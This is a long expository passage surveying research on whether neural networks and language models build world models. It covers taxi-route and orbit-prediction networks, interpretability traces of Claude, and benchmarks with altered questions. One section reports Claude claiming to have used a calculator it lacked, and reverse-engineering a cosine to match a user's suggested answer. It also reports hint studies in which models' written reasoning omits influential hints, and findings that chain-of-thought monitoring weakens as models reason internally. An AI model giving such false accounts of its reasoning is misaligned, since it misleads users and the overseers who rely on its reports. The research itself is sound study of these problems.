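The researchers then applied two stricter tests. The compression test compares two routes that have reached the same intersection and share a destination. The legal ways to continue don't depend on how the taxi got there, so a network with a good map should accept the same continuations after both routes. (A network "accepts" a continuation if it gives every step in it a probability above 1%.) The distinction test compares two different situations and checks whether the network accepts the continuations that are legal in one but not in the other.

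Another test forced the taxi off course with detours. In its harder version, a detour replaced the network's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest, but the destination always stayed reachable.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid rides, no detours | Valid rides, detours on 10% of moves | Valid rides, detours on 75% of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 6% | 0% |
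| Near-shortest | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 51% |
| (True map) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Finally, Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk network's rides. Their algorithm added a false street only when real streets could not account for a ride. The map still contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. As a control, they inserted random mistakes into correct rides at the network's own error rate, which gave a map much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network's map was incoherent, rather than a good map with occasional slips in using it.

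### An accurate map, badly used

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk network and found a very accurate map of Manhattan. At 99.6% of intersections, they could correctly read the taxi's location from the activations at least 90% of the time. The map also included the streets. Linear probes trained on some intersections correctly predicted where a given turn would lead from other intersections 89% of the time.

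The network also used this map. In one experiment, when the taxi was one move from its destination, the researchers edited the activations to place it at a different intersection, also one move away but in another direction. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the turn that would have been right from the false position. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it in only 8% of cases when the researchers inserted random intersections. A separate part of the activations encoded the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed it, over 99% of turns were still legal, but the share of long rides that reached their destination fell from 94% to 23%.

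Beckmann and colleagues trace the impossible map to how such a network stores the taxi's position. The network represents each intersection as a direction in a 1,600-dimensional space. At most 1,600 directions can be at right angles to one another, but the network represents over 4,500 intersections, mostly within 244 dimensions, so the directions overlap. Because of this overlap, called superposition, a signal for one intersection partly activates the signals for others. The signal for the true position is normally much the strongest, but if it weakens and noise builds up, the signal for a wrong intersection can become stronger. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's actual location.

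The signal was weakest when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Only 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides met both conditions. But the rides used to reconstruct the map were longer, with a median of 32 moves between start and destination instead of 9. On rides of that kind, these positions made up 5.4% of the total and accounted for 57% of the illegal moves. Errors clustered like this may distort a map more than the scattered mistakes in Vafa's control.

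Detours have a similar effect. A single forced turn did not disturb the network's sense of position any more than a turn it had chosen itself. But the lowest-ranked turn nearly always leads away from the destination, so a series of them puts the taxi on a long, strange route with far to go. In 10,000 rides with detours on 75% of moves, the network made an illegal move on 25.6%, stopped in the wrong place on 10.7% and arrived on 63.6%. (Vafa and colleagues had found 51% in a smaller sample.)

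The compression test can fail a network that has its position right, which is not what its designers intended. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that met at the same intersection. The network had the position right after both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. Its errors came later, during the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes the same and only moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

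To confirm the diagnosis, the researchers strengthened the signal for the taxi's true position after every move. On the long rides used for the map, the share without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success with detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and compression from 0.52 to 0.69. These gains support the explanation, but they are partial. The method is also not a remedy, because the network could lose track of the true position and the researchers had to supply it from outside.

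The evidence for an accurate map is weaker in the other two networks. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7% of intersections from the shortest-route network and 17.1% from the near-shortest one, and both failed on nearly every ride with heavy detours. How little these networks represent is not quite settled, because Vafa's own probe, which worked differently, had read the correct intersection from both in over 90% of examples. Still, someone choosing between the networks by the quality of their ordinary routes would have picked the one that found the shortest route 97% of the time, even though it had by far the worse map of the streets.

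A system can have an accurate world model and still fail when conditions change, so such a failure doesn't prove that it lacks one. A smaller network trained on the same kind of random walks had a map about as good as the large network's, yet it completed 77.5% of rides with heavy detours, while the large network completed 63.1%. The smaller network was better at keeping track of its position.

### Orbits without gravity

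People want world models partly because a good one can be used to answer questions that nobody asked during training. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with an "inductive bias probe". A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to fill gaps in one way rather than another when the data allow both. The probe examines how a trained network fills gaps in a new task and, despite its name, does not read activations.

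In one of their simpler worlds, for example, a walker starts at the left end of a line with five positions and can step right, step left or stay. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. The researchers toss a coin to label each position 0 or 1. They train the network briefly on 100 labelled sequences, then record which labels it gives to other sequences. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels.

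Write φ(x) for the position where sequence x ends, and m(x) for the label that the network gives it. If the network works from positions, two things should hold:

- when φ(x) = φ(x′), m(x) should equal m(x′) every time
- when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′), m(x) and m(x′) should differ as often as two coin tosses would.

A transformer scored 0.48 on the first and 0.68 on the second, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Yet in the original task, predicting the walker's next step, its top predictions were legal 100% of the time.

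In the paper's main experiment, the researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² (the share of variation that predictions account for) above 0.9999. In Newton's mechanics, the planets' motion depends on a state made up of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The inductive bias probe showed that the transformer did not use this state when it learned new tasks. It often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

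They then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. A program searched for the formula that best fitted the network's answers. For five different samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance plays no part. When the researchers gave the true state to a simple predictor that looks up the most similar known cases, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

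Vafa and colleagues say that the network behaves as if it built a different law for each sample. The network's predictions may instead just be poor, in which case a search for formulas will return a different one each time. On either reading, the network had learned to predict orbits without learning anything it could easily use to calculate a force.

The planets in the simulation do not pull on one another, so each moves along an exact ellipse. Johannes Kepler described such orbits decades before Newton explained them. A network that can work out the ellipse from past positions can predict later ones accurately without computing a force. On Andreas's scale, such a network would be an orrery rather than a simulator.

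*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to choices in the network's design. The original network received each coordinate as a token standing for one of 7,000 bins along an axis, rather than as a number. At the start of training, nothing marked bin 3,500 as closer to bin 3,501 than to bin 12. Training only partly fixed this. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover the bins' true locations from the network, they got an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. A network is unlikely to discover that force falls with the square of the distance if it doesn't represent distance accurately.

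Feeding the network plain numbers solves that problem, but small errors then grow because the network builds each prediction on the last. Liu and colleagues dealt with this by adding random noise to the past positions during training. Their networks then predicted orbits more accurately than the best versions that used bins, but they still learned ellipses.

The final change was to limit how far back the network could look. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's mechanics gives a planet's next position as approximately

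r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + (Δt)² a(t),

where r is now the planet's position relative to the sun and a is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and gravity supplies the rest. Only the last two positions matter. With 100 past positions available, the network represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the pattern reversed, and the force became readable with an R² of about 0.999.

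So the same type of network can learn either account of the same orbits, depending on how its designers set it up. This undercuts any claim that transformers cannot represent Newtonian forces. It gives less reason to hope that good predictions will lead to them, because the networks with the longer memory, which learned Kepler's account, predicted orbits better. A benchmark for orbit prediction would have scored them above the Newtonian networks. Liu and colleagues obtained the Newtonian networks by limiting memory to two positions, which they chose because they already knew the form of Newton's laws.

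They speculate that a force-based network would cope better with truly unfamiliar conditions. All the planets in their orbit dataset circle a star of the same mass, so even the Newtonian network could not learn how a heavier Sun would change an orbit. Their evidence also comes from probes, which show that one can read the force from the network, but not that the network uses it.

### Just enough of the board

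Vafa and colleagues also applied the inductive bias probe to networks trained on Othello. A trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning to predict moves had not made the network more likely to rely on the board state. This seems hard to reconcile with the finding that the board state can be read from Othello-GPT's internal activations and affects its moves.

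Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks further to output the whole board. These boards often contained mistakes but frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true ones. The networks were also worse at telling two boards apart if the same moves were legal on both. These results suggest that the networks had recovered what the paper calls "enough of" the board to calculate legal next moves. This is expected from Nayebi's theorems, since the original training tested only legal moves. It also fits earlier work, cited in the same paper, that describes Othello-GPT as a bag of heuristics, or a collection of separate rules of thumb.

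The taxi network shows a milder form of the same tendency. Intersections that allow the same turns have similar directions in its activations, and Beckmann and colleagues found that this limits the damage when the network confuses two of them, because a turn that is legal at one is usually legal at the other. The network could still tell nearly all the intersections apart, which shows that a network can group states by the moves they allow and also represent them individually.

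The Othello training was still useful for other tasks. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict whether a board had more black discs or white ones, which has little to do with which moves are legal. A transformer already trained to predict moves got 96% right, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch. The two results are compatible if the network represents most of the board but, given only 100 examples of a new task, tends to generalise from which moves are legal. If so, how well such a network answers new kinds of questions may depend on how much further training it has had.

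### From small models to large ones

These experiments show that training a network only to predict the next item in a sequence can produce a world model that the network then uses. This supports part of Sutskever's claim about text, and it makes Othello-GPT a counterexample to the inference that Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy.

It's harder to tell how often this happens in large models, partly because the small worlds are so simple. They have a limited number of states, and each move has one result. Beckmann and colleagues leave open what else a network would need in more complicated settings. The board and the street map also have no hidden confounders. The sequence of moves determines the state, so learning what follows a move is the same as learning what the move does. In the kidney-stone hospital, learning what followed a treatment was not the same as learning what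 the treatment did, so a network could predict as well there as the taxi model did in Manhattan and still recommend the wrong treatment.

Language models also learn from different data than these small networks did. In both Othello and Manhattan, networks learned more structure from random moves than from purposeful ones, and most human writing is purposeful. People write about what interests them and leave out what everybody knows. But the web also contains the rules of Othello, maps of New York and thousands of explanations of Newton's law, none of which the small networks received. A larger model won't necessarily do better, since the smaller taxi network handled detours better than the larger one.

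In one of two attempts to apply their tests to large language models, Vafa and colleagues (2024) gave models puzzles about three people sitting in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and it scored only 0.21 for compression. The taxi reanalysis is a reason for caution, since a low compression score there came from trouble with the continuations and not from misrepresenting the starting state. Nobody has shown which explanation holds for GPT-4, which is now far behind the best models.

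The other attempt, in an appendix to the 2025 paper, tested three leading models of that year: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, along with the size of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the missing values. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces. Within one solar system the masses never change, so the force multiplied by the squared distance is constant, and a model could calculate the missing values from that rule alone. Most of the answers were poor, and the search for formulas did not recover Newton's law from them.

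All three models could surely have stated that law if asked, but they failed to recognise that it applied. That is a more worrying failure for someone who wants to use a model on unlabelled data from a hospital or a power station. However, the test covered only five solar systems and required the models to write out hundreds of small numbers, so it can't show whether they lacked a physical model or had trouble with long calculations. The taxi network's errors looked like proof of a bad map until researchers examined its activations. They could do this because they had the network and knew the true map. Researchers usually have no complete map of a large language model's world, and those outside the company that built it usually don't have the network either.

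## Evidence from inside language models and from their written reasoning

Researchers at Anthropic can look inside their company's networks, but without such a map they can't list in advance everything to look for. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, reached its answers to particular questions.

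### Tracing an answer

A single neuron in such a network usually responds to many unrelated things, partly because of superposition, the overlap behind the taxi network's errors. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the first. It has 30 million units, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these units, called features, respond to one recognisable thing, such as the state of Texas. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it.

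For a given question, they then calculate how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the activity of later features, and how strongly it influenced the answer. The result is a diagram of arrows from the words of the question to the answer. They remove the weak arrows and group features with similar meanings. Because the diagram describes an imperfect imitation of Claude, it is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. To test it, they suppress or activate a group of features in Claude and check whether the answer changes as predicted.

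In one case, Claude was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and answered Austin. It might have memorised the answer, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. The diagram contained the second route, in which Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found using a similar question about Oakland. Claude now answered Sacramento, which a memorised sentence about Dallas would not have produced. The diagram also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so Claude used some plain recall as well. *ADAG* (2026) cites very similar two-step circuitry in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so the finding is not unique to Claude.

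Joining two stored facts is a modest achievement on Andreas's scale. It takes more than a table of finished answers, but it doesn't require a model of anything that changes.

A medical case comes closer to high-stakes use. A woman who was 30 weeks pregnant had severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. Asked to pick one other symptom to check for, Claude chose visual disturbances. This is a good choice because the findings suggest preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The question never mentioned preeclampsia, but features for it became active, mostly because of her pregnancy and high blood pressure. Those features then activated features for other symptoms of preeclampsia. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude chose decreased appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder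 or bile-duct disorder. Features for those disorders had been active from the start.

Claude represented a disease that nobody had named and used it to choose a question, but this doesn't show that it has a causal model of the disease. The researchers intervened on the network, which tests how Claude chose the question, not whether it can predict the effects of intervening on a patient. Inferring a disease from some symptoms, and further symptoms from the disease, requires only association, the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder. A network that had learned which findings tend to occur together, grouped by disease, could produce the same diagram. To find out whether Claude can work out what a treatment would do, researchers would have to trace how it answers a question about treatment.

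It was also a textbook case. In a less clear-cut one, a man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and Claude suggested asking about chest pain, which helps distinguish heart failure from a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. But the man's symptoms gave only weak input to the features for the second condition, and Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether Claude had compared the two conditions. They warn that their tools don't justify trusting a model's medical answers without a human expert.

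The published cases are also the ones where the method worked. It gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of what the network did. It treats as fixed which earlier words the network draws on at each step, so it can't explain why Claude attended to one symptom rather than another. A trace can establish that a mechanism exists, but finding nothing wrong gives little assurance, because the method could easily have missed the problem.

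### Rules of thumb that add up

A language model can reach a correct answer by an unfamiliar method. To add 36 and 59, Claude used two paths in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95.

Claude also uses the last-digit path outside explicit arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found it active when Claude predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 with one for adding two 9s, the predicted year changed to 1998.

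*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of four weaker models, concluded that they relied on a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorising answers or following an algorithm. About 200 neurons per layer accounted for most of the models' arithmetic. In Llama3-8B, the researchers could match 91% of these neurons to simple rules. One neuron, for example, becomes active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Given 226 − 68, several such neurons each add a little support for 158. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Wrong answers came mainly from rules that gave the right number too little support, not from a shortage of rules.

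Work from 2026 suggests that Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of one of those models, does arithmetic in a more orderly way. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a finding by Feucht and colleagues that the model uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary sums and for calculations with months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, it turns June into 6, adds 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 into February. The neurons represent the sum as positions on several circles, like the hands of a clock. A circle with five positions can't distinguish 14 from 4, 9 or 19, but one with twenty can. Together the circles carry out a general procedure, though each one alone might look like a narrow rule.

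Queloz and Beckmann argue that a model's use of a crude heuristic does not show that its answer came from an unsound procedure. For example, Claude adds by combining a rough estimate of the sum with the exact last digit. If the estimate is always less than 5 away from the true sum, the nearest number with the right last digit is always the right answer. If the estimate is sometimes off by more than 5, the answer will sometimes be wrong by 10. Whether the two heuristics amount to addition therefore depends on how well they work together across the whole range of sums, not on how crude each one is.

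Queloz and Beckmann cite a small model that reliably classified film reviews as favourable or unfavourable but relied on which actors the reviews named, so swapping a name often reversed the classification. In another case, a mechanism that correctly identified whether arguments were logically valid was active, but mechanisms that responded to how believable the premises were could outweigh it. Queloz and Beckmann would therefore say that a model understands what it is doing only when it has a sound mechanism that is activated and correctly applied in the case at hand and that controls the output.

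They also use this idea to argue against relying on a track record alone, as London's position might suggest doing. A doctor with a puzzling patient could ask how well the model has done on similar cases, but which cases count as similar depends on the cause of the illness, which is what she wants the model to tell her. This is a serious objection, but looking inside the model would not help her much at present. A trained researcher needs an hour or two to understand one of Anthropic's diagrams and more time to test it, and most prompts don't produce a satisfactory diagram.

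### Using a map and making one

Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, asks what else researchers could conclude if they established that a model has an accurate representation and uses it. In one respect, their conclusions could extend beyond the cases they tested. If a program holds an accurate map and searches it with a method that provably finds the shortest route, we can trust it on routes nobody has asked for.

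But a system that can use a map can't necessarily make one. Wu imagines two systems that have the same map of six places and search it the same way. Both then receive a full report of which places are connected in a different environment. One draws a new map, while the other keeps the old one. No question about the old map, however difficult, would have revealed this difference. Wu similarly distinguishes between learning a rule from a complete statement and learning it from examples, and between learning from supplied examples and choosing which observations to make.

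By this standard, the preeclampsia experiment supports the claim that Claude can recognise a disease from its signs and use the diagnosis to predict other signs, at least in cases like the one traced. Whether Claude could work out the signs of a new disease from patients' records is a separate question that the experiment doesn't address. Wu says this second ability needs its own evidence, not that language models lack it.

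Even the first, more generous conclusion requires knowing how a mechanism works throughout its range, and researchers rarely know this about a language model. Queloz and Beckmann report a 2026 experiment on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Researchers searched twenty times for a small part of the network that could perform a given task by itself, and found several such parts with little overlap. The mechanism traced on ordinary questions may therefore not be the one that answers an unusual question, and the trace can't show whether that other mechanism works as well.

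### Asking the model

Asking a model how it reached its answer is much easier than tracing its computation, but the model's account can be false. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the standard school method, and it is correct, but the trace of Claude's addition contained the same features as before, so Claude had not described what it actually did. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

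Claude gave that explanation after its answer. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These written steps can affect the answer because the model reads them as it continues. They can also be necessary, since a network can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next token.

Claude's written reasoning matches its internal computation in some cases but not in others. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, a trace of its internal computation showed that it did compute the square root of 64. On a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and apparently guessed. In another version of the problem, the user mentioned getting a final answer of 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude worked backward,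 divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the calculation Claude wrote changed to match.

Researchers measure how often this happens by planting hints. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered every question once without a hint and then with various hints pointing to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that answer. Hints added as text were influential 10,276 times, in about a third of attempts. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged depending on the hint. As a check, Young also searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three models.

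| What the hint said | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself chose this answer earlier | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
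| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

By the first measure, individual models acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, so even the best model left it out about one time in ten. Model size made little difference, but the scoring method made a large one, especially for the professor hint. A phrase search counted any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion.

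The wording of the hints probably matters too. Young adapted the design from a 2025 Anthropic study, which found acknowledgment rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and updates to the model may explain the difference. None of these percentages is a fixed property of a model. A rougher keyword count found that 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint but only 28.6% of the final answers did, which suggests that people who see only the final answer learn much less.

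*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to look harder at option C and find arguments for it, which then decide the answer. The model's written reasoning would be incomplete but not false. In high-stakes work, however, an omission can be as harmful as a falsehood, and a doctor would want to know if a diagnosis began with a stray remark in the referral letter.

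A more direct test is to interfere with the written steps, as Lindsey and colleagues did with features. Young describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut short the reasoning of Claude models or inserted mistakes into it. The answers depended on the written steps much more in some tasks than in others.

Written steps are most informative when a model can't reason without them, and models increasingly can. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models are better at reasoning without writing anything down when their base model has a lower perplexity. A base model is the network as it stands after pretraining, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts text, so lower is better. Some changes to the network's design also improve unwritten reasoning. The study also found that reinforcement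 learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning contains. Wang and colleagues call these two abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring to become harder as models improve. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that perplexity and unwritten reasoning are strongly correlated.

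This trend gives Sutskever's view some support, because it suggests that learning to predict text better also improves the reasoning a network can do internally. But it weakens written reasoning as evidence, which is the kind outsiders can check most easily. A model that can solve a problem without writing down its steps can also leave out the steps that mattered, and tracing works on too few prompts to make up for this. People who can't inspect the network's internals have to rely on its answers, for example by changing a question and checking whether the answer changes as it should.

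## Tests with altered questions and with new problems

An altered question is informative only if the tester knows how the alteration should affect the answer. In the kidney-stone table, for example, we can rename the treatments C and D and turn the kidney stones into gallstones. The reasoning stays the same, so a system that worked out the better treatment before should do so again. If we instead keep every number but replace stone size with blood pressure an hour after the operation, the right advice reverses, even though the table looks much the same.

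A system that had only memorised the textbook answer might well fail after the renaming. One that used a narrow rule of thumb, such as choosing the treatment that does better in both rows, would still answer the renamed question correctly but give the wrong advice about blood pressure.

### The same problem with other numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) made changes like the renaming to school mathematics problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark whose questions need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They turned 100 of the questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same 100-question test. The new numbers stayed close to the range of the originals, so harder arithmetic would not explain a lower score.

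The 25 models' scores varied between versions of the test. Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, scored over 12 percentage points higher on its best version than on its worst. Changing the numbers in the questions lowered scores more than changing the names. Twenty-one models did better on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions, though the drop was negligible for GPT-4o, then one of the best models. One possible reason for the drops is contamination, the presence of test questions or close variants of them in a model's training data.

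The uneven scores are weaker evidence than they seem. A student with an independent 85% chance of getting each question right would also do better on some versions than on others, and the best and worst of 50 scores would typically differ by about 16 points. Such a student may understand the problems perfectly well but make careless mistakes. The higher scores on the original questions are better evidence of recall, because careless mistakes would be just as common on questions that are on the web as on new ones.

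In a harsher test, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. For example, a question about how many apples a girl picked might mention that five of them were small. Scores fell by up to 65%, and including worked examples of the same question in the prompt helped little. The researchers suggested that the models were reproducing reasoning steps from their training data, which they called pattern matching. They meant something more flexible than recall, since a model can reuse a solution's steps without having seen the question.

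A tester can also keep the rules of a puzzle and make the puzzle bigger. Shojaee and colleagues (2025) did this with four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The researchers compared models that write out long reasoning with similar models that don't, for example DeepSeek's R1 with its V3. On small puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well or better. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better, and on large ones both kinds scored zero. Since the rules are the same at every size, the models' failure on large puzzles seemed to show that they had never really understood the rules.

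*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, appeared within weeks and attributed the models' failures to the tests. The shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 32,767 for fifteen disks. At ten tokens a move, that would take over 300,000 tokens, more than those models could write in one answer. Some of the other puzzles had no solution. The reply also argued that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty, because a simple rule gives every move in the Tower of Hanoi, while a puzzle with a much shorter solution may require a search.

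Output limits can explain failures only on puzzles whose solutions were too long to write, so the reply doesn't show that the models understood the others. But it does weaken the argument that the collapse shows a missing ability. The Manhattan taxi network had a similar problem, since its map was accurate but it tended to lose track of its position on long rides. The difference between not knowing the rule and failing to write out every move would have mattered little to somebody who needed all 1,023 moves in one written answer. It matters more if the model can write a program, because a model that knows the rule can then have the computer generate the moves.

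### Riddles without a trick

The opposite kind of change keeps a question looking much the same but alters the reasoning needed to answer it. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) applies this change to riddles. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, the next day, so there is no trick to explain. In another riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish and have one each, so there are four people.

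The researchers took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. They put all 60 questions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and repeated each question ten times. The models had to give one definitive answer and explain it in a sentence. Another language model scored the answers, accepting unexpected ones if they made logical sense, and its scores agreed closely with a person's on a sample of 240. The researchers also gave three riddles and three altered versions to each of 100 adults, and discarded answers from people who already knew the question.

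| | Real riddles | Look-alikes without a trick |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The models treated 49.7% of the look-alikes as trick questions, compared with 11.6% for people. This mistake accounted for 90.8% of the models' errors on the look-alikes. People tended to err by taking real riddles literally.

To check for memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. Those that reproduced more riddles also solved more, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Memorising a particular riddle made a model more likely to solve it but less likely to answer its look-alike correctly. This is the study's best evidence of recall, because general skill at riddles would be unlikely to help with one version and hurt with the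 other.

The study is limited because all nine models ran with extended reasoning (a long chain of thought) switched off. The failure is also not common to all language models. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 91% over riddles and look-alikes together, although it too did significantly worse on the look-alikes.

Some of the look-alike riddles are odd questions. Someone who asks how a cowboy could arrive on Sunday, stay one night and leave on Monday may well have misremembered the riddle, and a helpful listener might answer the original. Fascendini and colleagues consider a related defence, that expecting a trick is statistically sensible because nearly every riddle-like question online has one. They reply that the models still failed to check whether this question had one. That reply seems right for high-stakes use, because a patient may match a textbook case in every detail except the one that rules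 out the usual treatment. Researchers have altered medical exam questions in much the same way for this reason.

### Easy questions, many times over

Newer evidence comes from models that could reason at length. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that require the same skill but change details such as the names or layout. Every model answered every question six times.

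The usual score is the share of questions that a model gets right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues added a stricter one, the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right four times each, or 16 right answers in a row. If c of a model's six answers to a question are right, the chance that four of them picked at random are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things from a. A single wrong answer among the six cuts this from 1 to 5/15, or a third. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the score for the family.

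| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in 16 | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The best five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when they had to be right all 16 times. Some decline is inevitable, since small error rates compound. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent, its single-try score of 97.8% would fall to 70% (0.978¹⁶), but it scored 92.4% because its errors are concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. Across all the models, questions that a model got wrong every time caused about half of the shortfall from a perfect score, and inconsistent answers caused the rest. Asking a model the same question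 again and comparing the answers would therefore miss many of its errors.

Models seldom failed several questions in a family, as they should if they lacked a skill. When one of the twelve best models made mistakes in a family, they were usually all on one of the four questions, and models from different companies often failed on the same one. In a family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on one variant, but the models gave only 11 wrong answers in 324 attempts at the other three questions. This makes it harder to base trust on testing, because even three nearly identical questions did not reveal the problem with the fourth.

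A language model classified the wrong answers and attributed about 73% of them to misread pictures. In another 8%, the model being tested missed the changed detail and either solved the familiar version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise. So the mistake that Fascendini and colleagues found also occurs when models can reason at length. It made up less than 1% of all answers in this test, though many of the questions probably had no familiar version that could mislead a model.

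When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its 16-in-a-row score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and symbol handling, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. The riddle study ran its models with extended reasoning off, so it may understate what they could do.

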